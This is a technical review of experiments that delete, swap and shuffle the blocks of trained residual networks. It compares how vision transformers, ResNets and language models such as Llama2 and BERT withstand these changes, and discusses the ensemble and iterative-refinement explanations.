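# Skipping and reordering layers in vision transformers, compared with ResNets and language models

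## Residual blocks, the class token and the tests applied to trained networks

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies images. It cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks that differ only in their trained weights. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built it by changing as little as possible in the transformer, which researchers had developed for text. Language models are also stacks of transformer blocks. The ResNet, an older kind of image network, is a stack of blocks with a different internal design. All of these networks have residual connections, which carry a block's input around the block and add it to what the block computes.

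Residual connections make a crude experiment possible. A researcher takes a trained network, freezes its weights, removes a block or swaps the order of two, and measures how much worse the predictions get. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tried this on ResNets. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, removed blocks from vision transformers, and Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, both removed and swapped blocks in language models. The usual summary of the language results is that the middle blocks tolerate these changes while the first and last do not. It is hard to tell whether vision transformers share this pattern, because the networks differ in depth, in how they produce a prediction and in the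 scores that researchers report for them.

### The residual update

Number the blocks from 1 to L and write yₗ for the vectors that leave block l. In the notation of Veit and colleagues, each block computes

yₗ = yₗ₋₁ + fₗ(yₗ₋₁)

where fₗ stands for all the computation inside the block and the lone yₗ₋₁ is the residual connection. A block therefore adds an update to its input and leaves the rest in place. For a network of four blocks, the whole computation comes to

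y₄ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + f₃(y₂) + f₄(y₃)

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derive the general result that the vectors at any deep point equal the vectors at any shallower point plus the sum of the updates in between. A plain network, which has no residual connections, instead computes f₄(f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀)))). If f₂ is removed, f₃ receives numbers that may have little in common with its inputs during training.

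Deleting block 2 from the residual network changes the input to block 3 from y₁ + f₂(y₁), which it received during training, to y₁. The new input is close to the usual one only if the update f₂(y₁) is small relative to y₁. The algebra guarantees that the vector still has the right dimensions, but not that block 3 computes anything useful from it. The deletion also affects later updates, because f₃ and f₄ now act on altered inputs.

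Why trained blocks still work after unfamiliar predecessors is therefore an empirical question. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that residual connections lead the middle blocks of a language model to share a representation space, so that a given direction in the vectors has much the same meaning from one block to the next. They leave a full explanation to future work. Veit and colleagues instead describe a ResNet as a collection of many paths of different lengths, half of which remain when one block is deleted.

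The sum is exact only if nothing alters the vectors carried along the residual path. In the original ResNet, a nonlinearity after each addition sets negative values to zero, so the sum is only an approximation. Kaiming He and colleagues later moved that step inside the block. The original vision transformer already meets the condition because its normalisation steps are inside the blocks, before each computation and off the residual path.

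### One image through a vision transformer

Take an image of 384 by 384 pixels and patches of 16 by 16. With height H, width W and patch side P, the number of patches is

N = HW / P² = (384 × 384) / (16 × 16) = 576

or 24 rows of 24. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these into a vector of length D, which is 768 in the model called ViT-Base, 1,024 in ViT-Large and 1,280 in ViT-Huge. The results are the patch tokens.

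The network places one extra vector, the class token, in front of the patch vectors. It starts as the same learned vector for every image, so at first it carries no information about the current one. The network then adds a learned position embedding to each of the 577 vectors, since otherwise it would have no record of where in the image a patch came from. Dosovitskiy and colleagues left the position embeddings out of a Base model. Its accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from 64.2% to 61.4% in a test that fits a linear classifier to five images per class.

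The vectors next pass through the blocks: 12 in ViT-Base, 24 in ViT-Large and 32 in ViT-Huge. Each block has two parts. The attention layer moves information between tokens. For every token it computes a set of weights over all the tokens, based on how well the token's "query" vector matches each of their "key" vectors, and returns the weighted sum of their "value" vectors. Several such operations, called heads, run side by side. The MLP layer, a small two-layer network, then processes each token separately. Both parts have their own residual connection, so if A and M stand for the attention and MLP computations, the update of a whole block is

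f(y) = A(y) + M(y + A(y))

A researcher can therefore remove A alone, M alone or the whole block, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues did all three.

After the last block, the readout normalises the final vector of the class token and uses it to compute one score per class, which for ImageNet means 1,000 scores. The readout does not use the 576 patch tokens. Information from the patches can therefore reach the prediction only through attention layers that move it into the class token, and whatever the last block adds to the patch tokens has no effect on the prediction.

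A vision transformer can classify the average of its final patch tokens instead of using a class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this worked about as well once they had changed the learning rate.

### How ResNets and language models differ

A ResNet block uses convolutions, small filters that slide across a grid of features, so each output depends on a neighbourhood of the grid. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the common form as two 3 × 3 convolutions, plus a 1 × 1 convolution where the resolution or the number of channels (the features stored at each grid position) has to change. In a vision transformer, any token can use information from any other from the first block onwards.

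A ResNet also reduces the resolution of the image in steps. *FishNet* (2019) uses "stage" to mean a stack of blocks that work at one resolution. Between stages the number of channels changes, so the residual connection can't pass its input along unchanged. He and colleagues count two such places in their networks for CIFAR, a set of small images, and three in those for ImageNet. For this reason Veit and colleagues swapped only blocks with matching dimensions and left the resolution-reducing blocks in place. A vision transformer keeps the same D throughout, so any of its blocks fits in any position. "Reordering" is therefore arguably a more severe change for a vision transformer than for a ResNet, where every block stays at its original resolution.

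The language models in this comparison are mostly decoders, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Their blocks also consist of an attention layer and an MLP layer, although Lad and colleagues note that in the Pythia family the two run in parallel on the same input. Attention in a decoder is causal, meaning that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. At every position, the readout assigns a probability to each entry in a vocabulary of typically tens of thousands. A passage of 1,000 tokens therefore yields about 1,000 predictions, compared with one for an image.

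Sun and colleagues tested the decoder Llama2 and BERT, an older language model. BERT is more similar to the vision transformer because its attention runs in both directions and Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the class token from it.

### The tests on a network of four blocks

The table shows each test applied to blocks 1 to 4. The last column gives the vectors that enter block 4, which show what each test changes.

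| Test | Order of execution | Input to block 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1-2-3-4 | y₁ + f₂(y₁) + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁)) |
| Deletion of block 2 | 1-3-4 | y₁ + f₃(y₁) |
| Adjacent swap of 2 and 3 | 1-3-2-4 | y₁ + f₃(y₁) + f₂(y₁ + f₃(y₁)) |
| Middle-only shuffle | 1-2-3-4 or 1-3-2-4, at random | one of the two above |
| Full shuffle | any of 24 orders, such as 3-1-4-2 | for 3-1-4-2: y₀ + f₃(y₀) + f₁(y₀ + f₃(y₀)) |
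| Substitution of 2 for 3 | 1-2-2-4 | y₁ + f₂(y₁) + f₂(y₁ + f₂(y₁)) |
| Parallel execution of 2 and 3 | 1-(2 and 3)-4 | y₁ + ½[f₂(y₁) + f₃(y₁)] |

Deleting a block removes its update and changes the input to every later block, whereas swapping two neighbouring blocks keeps both updates and changes only the inputs to those two. The updates f₂(y₁) and f₃(y₁) cancel when the two orders are compared, so to a first approximation the orders differ by how much f₃ changes when f₂(y₁) is added to its input, minus how much f₂ changes when f₃(y₁) is added to its input. A swap should therefore do less damage than a deletion where neighbouring blocks depend little on each other. To allow this comparison, Lad and colleagues pair a swap that runs five blocks as 1-2-4-3-5 with the deletion 1-2-4-5, so the two runs differ only in whether block 3 runs late or not at all.

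A middle-only shuffle of two blocks either swaps them or leaves them in place, but ten middle blocks have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Researchers can therefore test only a sample of them, and Sun and colleagues average over ten random orders. They also run the middle blocks in exact reverse.

*LayerShuffle* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2024) applies the full shuffle to vision transformers. Any block, including the first and the last, can move to any position.

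Substitution keeps the number of updates constant, so it tests whether a block's own weights matter or whether any nearby block would work as well. Sun and colleagues use an extreme version, replacing all the middle blocks with copies of the centre block.

Parallel execution gives several blocks the same input and averages their outputs. Averaging shrinks each block's update to half its size with two blocks and to a tenth with ten. A poor result could therefore come from the smaller updates or from no longer running the blocks one after another.

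These tests assume a frozen model, because retraining would let the other blocks adjust to the change. Some published results don't meet this condition. The standard evaluation of BERT includes further training, so Sun and colleagues report separate results in which only an added output layer could adapt.

### What a tolerant middle and fragile ends would look like

Let s₀ be the score of the intact network, sₗ its score with block l disturbed, and c the score of random guessing. The damage at position l is then

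dₗ = 1 − (sₗ − c) / (s₀ − c)

which is 0 when nothing has changed and 1 when the network does no better than chance. (Sun and colleagues put their Llama2 benchmark scores on the same kind of scale.) The depth profile is the plot of dₗ against l. A network has a tolerant middle and fragile ends if the damage is large at the first block and at the last, while every block in between shows a small value and the values between have no marked slope or peak. An invented 12-block example would be 0.80 at block 1, between 0.02 and 0.06 at blocks 2 to 11, and 0.50 at block 12.

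The definition requires fragility at both ends of the network. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a language model that does not meet it, because only deleting the very first block was crucial and every other deletion raised the error almost imperceptibly. Researchers should also decide how many blocks count as an end before they see the plot. Otherwise, nearly any profile that rises towards the outer blocks will qualify.

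Deleting one block at a time gives the clearest profile of how much each block matters. Swapping adjacent blocks gives only L − 1 measurements for L blocks, and because the first swap involves both blocks 1 and 2, the damage it causes cannot be attributed to block 1 alone. Shuffling only the middle blocks leaves the outer ones in place, so it cannot show how fragile those are. A full shuffle almost always moves the first or last block. In a 12-block network, both keep their places in only 1 of every 132 random orders, so the network can collapse under full shuffling even if its middle blocks tolerate reordering.

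### Why raw comparisons mislead

One block is 8.3% of a 12-block network such as ViT-Base, 3.1% of a 32-block network such as Llama2-7B, and 1.9% of the 54-block ResNet that Veit and colleagues used for most of their tests. An experimenter would have to delete two or three blocks from Llama2-7B, or four or five from the ResNet, to remove the same share as one block of ViT-Base. Saying that a network is robust to the loss of any one block is therefore a much weaker claim when the network is deeper.

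Blocks also vary in size. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 blocks, while Pythia-1.4B has 1.4 billion and 24. Dividing the totals gives roughly 31 million and 58 million parameters per block. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 withstood their interventions better partly because its blocks are smaller and partly because it was trained with dropout, which randomly silences parts of the network during training. Their comparison does not separate the two explanations.

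Sun and colleagues plot damage against the share of blocks removed for Llama2 models of 32, 40 and 80 blocks, which only partly corrects for depth. If only the first and last blocks were fragile at any depth, they would make up 17% of a 12-block network and under 4% of a 54-block one. Deleting three blocks at random would then remove at least one fragile block 45% of the time in the shallow network and 11% of the time in the deep one. The shallow network would look more brittle even if its middle blocks were equally tolerant of removal.

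The choice of measure can distort the comparison just as badly. Vision papers usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class gets the highest score. Language papers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Suppose a deletion cuts the probability of the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.40 and every other answer stays below 0.40. Top-1 accuracy does not change, but perplexity for that prediction rises from 1.11 to 2.5. In a photograph of a single clear object, the best class often scores far above the runner-up, whereas many words could plausibly continue a sentence. Equal internal disturbances may well therefore appear to damage a language model but not a vision transformer.

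Accuracy and perplexity also behave differently under severe damage. Accuracy over 1,000 classes cannot fall much below 0.1%, so it cannot distinguish between two disturbances that both reduce it to that level. Perplexity has no comparable upper limit. A fragile first block will therefore stand out far more in a perplexity profile than in an accuracy profile of the same network.

Lad and colleagues partly avoid this problem by recording several quantities. One is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the disturbed model's probabilities have moved from those of the intact model. They also record how often the two models agree on the top prediction and how much the entropy, or spread, of the probabilities changes. The same measurements would work on a vision transformer's 1,000 class scores, and comparing them would be fairer than comparing accuracy with perplexity.

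Which disturbance is worse can depend on the measure. In *Shortened LLaMA* (2024), which Sun and colleagues cite, Kim and colleagues pruned language models with more than 5 billion parameters. Removing individual attention and MLP layers gave better accuracy on downstream tasks than removing whole blocks, but worse perplexity.

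## Deleting and reordering blocks in ResNets

Veit and colleagues investigated why a trained ResNet still works after it loses a block. They described the network as a collection of paths, then deleted and swapped blocks to test whether the paths depend on one another.

### Eight paths through three blocks

For a network of three blocks, substituting each block's output into the next until only the first input y₀ is left gives

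y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

At each block, the data can pass through the computation f or go around it along the residual connection, so three blocks give 2³ = 8 paths from input to output. Each path can be labelled with three digits, with 1 for a block it goes through and 0 for a block it bypasses. Deleting block 2 removes the four paths with a 1 in the middle and leaves 000, 001, 100 and 101. In a network of n blocks, deleting any one block leaves half of the 2ⁿ paths. A plain network has no residual connections, so its only path goes through every layer.

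The eight paths are not eight separate terms in a sum. Block 3 applies a nonlinear function to everything that reaches it at once, so the output does not split into one contribution per path. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive a more exact version. They multiply every update by a factor λ and expand the result around the first input:

yₙ = y₀ + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(y₀) + λ² Σᵢ﹤ⱼ f′ⱼ(y₀) fᵢ(y₀) + terms in λ³ and higher

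Here f′ⱼ is the derivative of fⱼ, which describes how block j's update responds to a small change in its input. The first sum has one term per block, and the second has one per pair of blocks. Dherin and Munn treat each sum as an ensemble, but note that the analogy with an ordinary ensemble is not exact because the paths share parameters.

### Deleting one block

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and used a 200-layer ResNet with 66 blocks for ImageNet. Their control was a 15-layer VGG, an older type of convolutional network without residual connections. They gave every VGG layer 128 channels so that they could remove any one layer without a mismatch in dimensions. They trained none of these networks with stochastic depth, a method that randomly drops blocks during training.

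Deleting any single layer of the VGG raised its error on CIFAR-10 to 90%, which is chance level. Deleting a single block of the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the downsampling blocks, which reduce the resolution at the start of a new stage. Removing them had a modest effect, even though Veit and colleagues kept the projection, the learned map that replaces the plain residual connection where the dimensions change. The ImageNet network behaved similarly, with somewhat larger effects at the downsampling blocks.

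Deleting a block from the CIFAR-10 network therefore has about the same effect at any depth, except at the two stage boundaries, about one third and two thirds of the way through, where the effect is slightly larger. The first and last blocks are not especially sensitive to deletion, which differs from the pattern usually reported for language models.

The VGG is an imperfect control. Each of its 15 layers makes up 6.7% of the network, more than three times the share of one ResNet block. But this difference in depth can't fully explain the contrast, because the ResNet also still worked after losing a much larger share.

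### Deleting many blocks

An ensemble is usually a set of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Its performance declines gradually as models are removed. Veit and colleagues tested whether a 54-block ResNet behaves the same way by deleting random sets of blocks. The error rose smoothly, from 0.061 for the intact network to around 0.2 after ten deletions. This is about 0.17 on the damage scale, where 0 is no change and 1 is chance. Ten blocks are 19% of the network, a slightly larger share than two blocks of ViT-Base. After twenty deletions, performance dropped severely.

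The number of remaining paths alone does not explain these figures. Deleting ten blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, or about one in a thousand. (Veit and colleagues give this fraction as roughly 10⁻⁶, which is the value for twenty deletions.) Since the network keeps most of its accuracy after losing 99.9% of its paths, it cannot depend on all paths equally.

Veit and colleagues argue that the short paths matter most. Path lengths follow a binomial distribution, so more than 95% of the paths in this network go through 19 to 35 blocks. They measured the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, along single paths and found that it shrank roughly exponentially with length. When they multiplied the gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length, almost all of the total came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network with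 only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which centred the path lengths on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full model, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Deletions remove long paths faster than short ones. If an experimenter deletes d of n blocks, the fraction of paths of length x that survive is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. Ten deletions from 54 blocks leave 34% of the paths of length 5, 8% of those of length 11, 1.5% of those of length 17 and 0.04% of those of length 27. So the short paths do survive better, but most paths in the range that Veit and colleagues consider important still disappear. The gradient also measures what trains the network, which is not necessarily what its predictions depend on afterwards. The path count therefore explains the mild damage only in part.

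*BlockDrop* (2017) also objects that Veit and colleagues removed the same blocks for all images, although the best blocks to remove may differ between images. If so, the network needs fewer blocks for a given image than the error after ten deletions suggests.

### Swapping blocks within a stage

For the reordering test, Veit and colleagues picked random pairs of blocks and exchanged the two members of each pair. They plotted the error against Kendall's tau, a measure of how similar two orders of the same items are. To compute it, take every possible pair of blocks and check whether the two still run in their original order. If C pairs do and D pairs do not,

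τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The original order has τ = 1, an exact reversal has τ = −1, and random orders average 0. Four blocks form six pairs. The order 1-3-2-4 reverses one of them, which gives τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67, while 4-2-3-1 reverses five and gives −0.67.

The error rose smoothly as tau fell. Veit and colleagues found this surprising, since swapping creates paths that the network never used in training. But blocks could move only within their own stage, because swaps required matching dimensions and the downsampling blocks stayed fixed. The standard 110-layer design has three stages of 18 blocks. If tau covers all 54 blocks, randomly shuffling the movable blocks within each stage would give an average tau of about 0.70, and reversing their order within every stage would lower it only to 0.41, whereas shuffling all 54 blocks freely would give an average of 0. The experiment therefore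 covers mild and moderate reordering and does not test what happens when a late block runs near the start of the network.

Tau also does not show how far blocks have moved. Exchanging two blocks nine places apart reverses the order of 17 pairs, the same number as 17 separate swaps of neighbouring blocks. The plot pools swaps from all depths, so it does not show how the effect of reordering varies with depth either.

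The expansion by Dherin and Munn suggests why error might follow tau. The first sum is the same in any order. The second has one term per pair of blocks, and reversing blocks i and j replaces f′ⱼfᵢ with f′ᵢfⱼ. Up to second order, reordering therefore changes the output by one such difference for every reversed pair, and tau counts those pairs. Error would then rise gradually in any stack of residual blocks with small enough updates, whether or not its paths behave like an ensemble. The higher-order terms may not be small in a deep network without scaled updates, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

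### Blocks that refine one estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, pointed out that the ensemble reading does not explain how a block can work when its input has changed. They proposed that the blocks of a stage all work on the same representation. The first block makes a rough estimate, and each later block improves it without changing what the features stand for. A new kind of representation begins only where a projection changes the dimensions, at the boundary between stages.

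They express this as a condition on every feature in a stage:

E[aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ] = 0

where aᵢᵏ is the value of feature i after block k, Aᵢ is the value towards which the feature is converging, and E is the average over images. Each block's estimate may be imprecise for a particular image, but it is correct on average.

Greff and colleagues tested the condition on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 ImageNet validation images. In the first three stages, the mean error was close to zero and its spread narrowed from block to block, as expected if the blocks refine an estimate. The three-block fourth stage tended to underestimate the final values. Greff and colleagues also reproduce visualisations of one filter across the three blocks of the first stage. Of the nine image patches that activate the filter most strongly in the first block, three show light sources and six show bright reflections. In later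 blocks, eight of the nine show reflections.

The numerical test is fairly weak evidence. Aᵢ is unknown, so any test needs a substitute, and the natural choice is the output at the end of the stage. But even a random walk tends to get closer to its own end point, so moving towards that output is not strong support for the claim. The visualisations support it more directly, because they show a filter that becomes more selective while responding to much the same thing.

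### Where the two readings differ

Under both readings, deleting one block from a stage should do little harm, either because half of the paths remain (the ensemble reading) or because the next block receives only a slightly worse version of a familiar input (the refinement reading). Veit and colleagues' single deletions therefore do not favour either reading. Their multiple deletions do not either, since removing more ensemble members and removing more refinement steps should both cause a gradual decline.

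Swapping blocks within a stage does not distinguish between the interpretations either. Swapping two neighbouring blocks changes only the quarter of paths that pass through both, so counting paths suggests that a swap does less damage than a deletion. Greff and colleagues would also expect little damage, because neighbouring blocks do similar work on the same representation. They allow that a network could learn to depend on a particular order, so a moderate rise in error would not easily refute their account.

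Stage boundaries offer a better comparison. Every block lies on exactly half of the paths, so counting paths gives no reason to expect downsampling blocks to matter more than others. Greff and colleagues expect a difference because the first block of a stage supplies the estimate that the rest refine. The peaks in the deletion results fit their account better. However, the projection that remains after deletion may already partly change the representation, so their account could fit either a large peak or a small one.

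Moving a block into a different stage would be a sharper test of Greff and colleagues' account. If they are right, the block would receive features it cannot use, and the damage should be much greater than from a swap of the same distance within a stage. This test isn't possible in a ResNet because the dimensions differ between stages. Hierarchical vision transformers also have stages and the same limitation.

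### Later tests

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues deleted single blocks from four ResNet designs trained on CIFAR-10 (*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, 2017). Two use learned projections between stages. The third keeps the same resolution and number of channels throughout, and the fourth reduces resolution by averaging neighbouring positions, which needs no learned weights.

| Design | Blocks | Learned projections | Effect of deleting the first blocks |
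|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-110 | 54 | 2 | No drastic loss |
| Wide ResNet | 12 | 2 | No drastic loss |
| Single representation | 10 | None | Catastrophic loss |
| Average pooling | 30 | None | Catastrophic loss |

Depth does not explain the split, because the wide network has fewer blocks than the average-pooling one. Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that a network has to transform its input substantially near the start, and that the first blocks do this when there is no projection to do it. In the two designs without projections, the first block's update was up to twice as large as its input, and later updates were much smaller. The designs also differ in width and number of parameters, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the projections. Still, the single-representation design is the closest of the four to a standard vision transformer, which also keeps one vector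 size throughout. It was sensitive to the deletion of its first block, but deleting most of its later blocks had minimal effect.

They also gave the refinement reading a more precise form. If the updates are small, the final loss is approximately

Loss(y_L) ≈ Loss(yᵢ) + Σⱼ fⱼ(yⱼ₋₁) · ∂Loss/∂yⱼ₋₁

with the sum running over the blocks after block i. A block lowers the loss when its update points against the gradient. Measured across all four designs, the updates did so at every block, and most strongly at the later ones. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks tend to build new representations and later blocks to refine them.

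If later blocks refine repeatedly, running one again should do no harm. But when Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of ResNet-110 for 20 extra steps, the vectors grew out of control. After they scaled down the block's output, accuracy on about 51 borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, although the loss on the whole test set increased.

Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, repeated the test without such scaling on six copies of a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10. Deleting any block except the first had a negligible effect. When they skipped the rest of a stage and passed its intermediate vectors straight to the next stage, accuracy improved smoothly with each additional block kept. Both results fit the refinement reading. But when they ran the last block of a stage up to 16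 more times, the error increased in every stage. They compare the network to something that approaches its target at a steady speed and then overshoots. The increase in error is evidence against the idea that the blocks repeat one convergent procedure. It is weaker evidence against Greff and colleagues' looser claim, since a fixed sequence of different refinements need not remain stable when its last step is repeated.

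Later work also gives the ensemble reading some support. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes a 14-layer network that runs ten residual functions side by side in each block. With the same 1.7 million parameters as 110-layer ResNets, it reached 6.42% error on CIFAR-10, against 6.61% for the original ResNet and 6.37% for the later version. This shows that a shallow network can match a deep one, but not that the deep one works the same way internally. *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think* (Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand, 2025) compared networks simplified after training and found that those with a mix of path lengths outperformed those with a single length. This suggests that short paths do more than make training easier, but the comparison does not test whether the paths are independent.

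Neither reading takes account of a network's spare capacity. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko, 2016) notes that nothing forces the gradient through the blocks, so perhaps only a few learn anything useful, or many contribute very little. Deleting a block would then be harmless because the block did not do much.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, provide evidence for this. In ResNets that were large relative to their training data, they found long runs of layers with nearly identical representations. They then deleted blocks one after another from the end of each stage. Removing blocks from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy in networks with such a run, but reduced it in networks without one. The same architecture could develop these runs when trained on less data. The number of paths cannot explain that change, because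 it stays the same.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, found a related effect when they reset a block's weights to their values before training instead of deleting the block. The reset raised the error less in deeper networks and more on a harder task. On CIFAR-10, the average error of ResNet-50 rose from 8.4% to 9.8%, but that of ResNet-152 only from 8.5% to 8.7%. On ImageNet, the harder task, the error of ResNet-50 rose from 34.7% to 38.5% and that of ResNet-152 from 31.7% to 32.4%. These averages cover all blocks except the first of each stage. In smaller networks such as ResNet-18, many blocks that had tolerated the reset on CIFAR-10 became sensitive to it on ImageNet. Veit and colleagues measured their nearly flat profiles on networks of 110 and 200 layers, where a single block contributes least.

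## Deleting and reordering blocks in language models

A deep ResNet tolerates the loss of almost any single block, but language models usually tolerate the loss of a middle block better than the loss of one near either end. The evidence for this pattern comes mainly from two 2024 papers, and tests on newer models support only part of it. Deleting the first block badly damages almost every model. Deleting the last block badly damages some models but not others, and at least one small model depends heavily on a block in its middle.

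### One block or one pair at a time

Lad and colleagues tested 16 decoders from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The models have 12 to 48 blocks and 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted each block in turn, then swapped each pair of adjacent blocks, and ran the altered models on a million tokens of mixed text. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy.

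That range must exclude the first block, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The disturbed models spread their probability over a very large number of tokens, which is close to guessing, rather than repeating a single token.

Results vary more for the last blocks. Swapping the last two did similar damage in some models, but most of the GPT-2 models' predictions stayed the same. On three benchmarks that Lad and colleagues ran on all 16 models, disturbing the last block generally reduced performance severely.

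In the middle of the network, swaps did less damage than deletions. To see why, Lad and colleagues compared the output of each swapped attention and MLP layer in Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL with its usual output, and with the usual output of the layer it replaced. Most layers produced much the same output in their new position. In the first half of the network, a moved MLP layer's output also resembled that of the layer it replaced. Around the midpoint this resemblance fell sharply, and the outputs of neighbouring layers became nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions.

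Swapping blocks may therefore be harmless for different reasons at different depths. Neighbouring blocks seem to do overlapping work in the first half of the model, and separate work that does not depend much on order in the second half. This interpretation is based on only two models, but later measurements on a much larger model are consistent with it.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues interpret the profile as four stages. In the first, detokenization, the early blocks combine neighbouring tokens, such as the fragments of a single word, and their attention falls mostly on the few tokens just before the current one. The second stage is feature engineering. A simple classifier trained on the internal vectors can judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and it does so best around the middle of the network. However, applying the readout at that depth still gives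 a very uncertain prediction.

Prediction ensembling starts near the midpoint. From there, early readouts move steadily towards the final prediction, and many MLP neurons raise the probability of particular tokens. Residual sharpening follows in the last few blocks, where neurons that lower probabilities outnumber those that raise them and the MLP updates grow.

Deleting or swapping blocks does little damage throughout feature engineering and prediction ensembling, with no peak where one stage gives way to the other, so these experiments alone would not reveal four stages. The boundary between those two stages comes from the early readouts and the neuron counts. A vision transformer could therefore show the same pattern of damage without having the same stages. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries approximate and allow that stages may overlap within a block.

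### Disturbing many middle blocks at once

Sun and colleagues found much the same pattern in Llama2-7B. They skipped single blocks and switched neighbouring ones, then scored the model on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word. Only the first few and last few blocks were sensitive to these changes.

The main experiments disturb a run of consecutive blocks centred on the middle of the network. The run widens from one block to nearly all of them, while the blocks outside it keep their normal places. A wider run contains more blocks and also comes closer to the fragile ends, so the experiments don't separate these two causes of damage.

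Sun and colleagues scored Llama2-7B on five benchmarks and took the median. The variants rank as follows, from least to most harmful.

| Rank | What happens to the middle blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | They run in parallel, and their averaged output passes through them again, three times in all |
| 2 | They run in random order |
| 3 | They run in reverse order |
| 4 | They run in parallel once |
| 5 | The model skips them |
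| 6 | Copies of the centre block replace them |

All but the last of these variants degraded the scores gradually. Both reordered versions scored higher than skipping, so the blocks must still contribute something useful when their inputs come from blocks they didn't follow in training. But the order also matters, because reversal scored lower than a random order. Sun and colleagues point out that a random order always preserves at least as much of the trained sequence as a full reversal.

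Reversing the middle 17 of 32 blocks reverses 136 of the 496 pairs of blocks, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.45. Shuffling the same blocks reverses 68 pairs on average and gives a tau of 0.73. Both values are in the range that Veit and colleagues could reach in a ResNet by moving blocks within stages. So neither the language model results nor the ResNet results cover a free shuffle of the whole network.

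The gain from looping has two possible explanations. Sun and colleagues suggest that some blocks contribute only after other blocks have prepared their input, so a second pass gives them another chance to contribute. Each extra pass also restores some of the size that each update loses through averaging. Both explanations fit the finding that the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel blocks, except when those blocks made up nearly the whole network. Summing the outputs instead of averaging them, or rescaling the average, would help distinguish the two explanations.

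Sun and colleagues found that skipping a given share of blocks had similar effects on the scores of Llama2-7B, 13B and 70B. This suggests that the share of blocks skipped matters more than the number.

Model family mattered more. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B tolerated the changes less well, especially changes of order. Depth cannot explain the difference between Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, because both have 32 blocks. One other difference is that Pythia runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel. Lad and colleagues also found that in the later half of Pythia-1.4B, attention layers changed their output more when they were moved, whereas those of GPT-2 XL became more interchangeable. Neither paper isolates the cause. Because the pattern varies this much between decoders of similar size, it is a loose standard for judging vision transformers.

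### Steeper losses on mathematics and reasoning

The median does not show the large differences between tasks. Llama2-7B's performance fell most on GSM8K (school-level math word problems) and ARC (science exam questions). It fell less on HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a text) and WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to). Running the middle blocks in parallel led to a gradual decline on every benchmark except GSM8K.

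Sun and colleagues infer that mathematics and reasoning depend more on the order of the blocks, perhaps because the model does some steps in sequence within a single pass. In one of their examples, the intact model correctly calculates that three pairs of shorts at $16.50 each cost $49.50. With a few central blocks run in parallel, the model sets up the same multiplication but answers $50.50, and makes similar errors in the lines that follow.

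Test format may account for part of the gap. A GSM8K answer is a chain of generated tokens, and one wrong digit can spoil it. If an altered model gets each critical token right 98% of the time, it gets 50 in a row right only 36% of the time. On HellaSwag, the model only has to choose between given endings. ARC fits this explanation less well because its questions are also multiple choice, so format probably does not explain the whole gap.

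Image classification needs a single choice for each image, so ImageNet accuracy should change more like a HellaSwag score than a GSM8K score when blocks are deleted or reordered, even if vision transformers and language models were equally sensitive internally.

### BERT as the closest match

BERT-Large is a better comparison for a vision transformer than any decoder. Like ViT-Large, it has two-way attention, a class token and 24 blocks. Sun and colleagues tested it on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language benchmarks that includes judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a review is positive. These tasks require one judgement per input, as an ImageNet test does.

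BERT's performance also declined gradually when its middle blocks ran in a different order or some of them were skipped. Looped parallel execution again did the least harm, and repeating the centre block did the most. BERT uses neither causal attention nor next-token prediction, so the middle blocks' tolerance of these changes doesn't depend on either.

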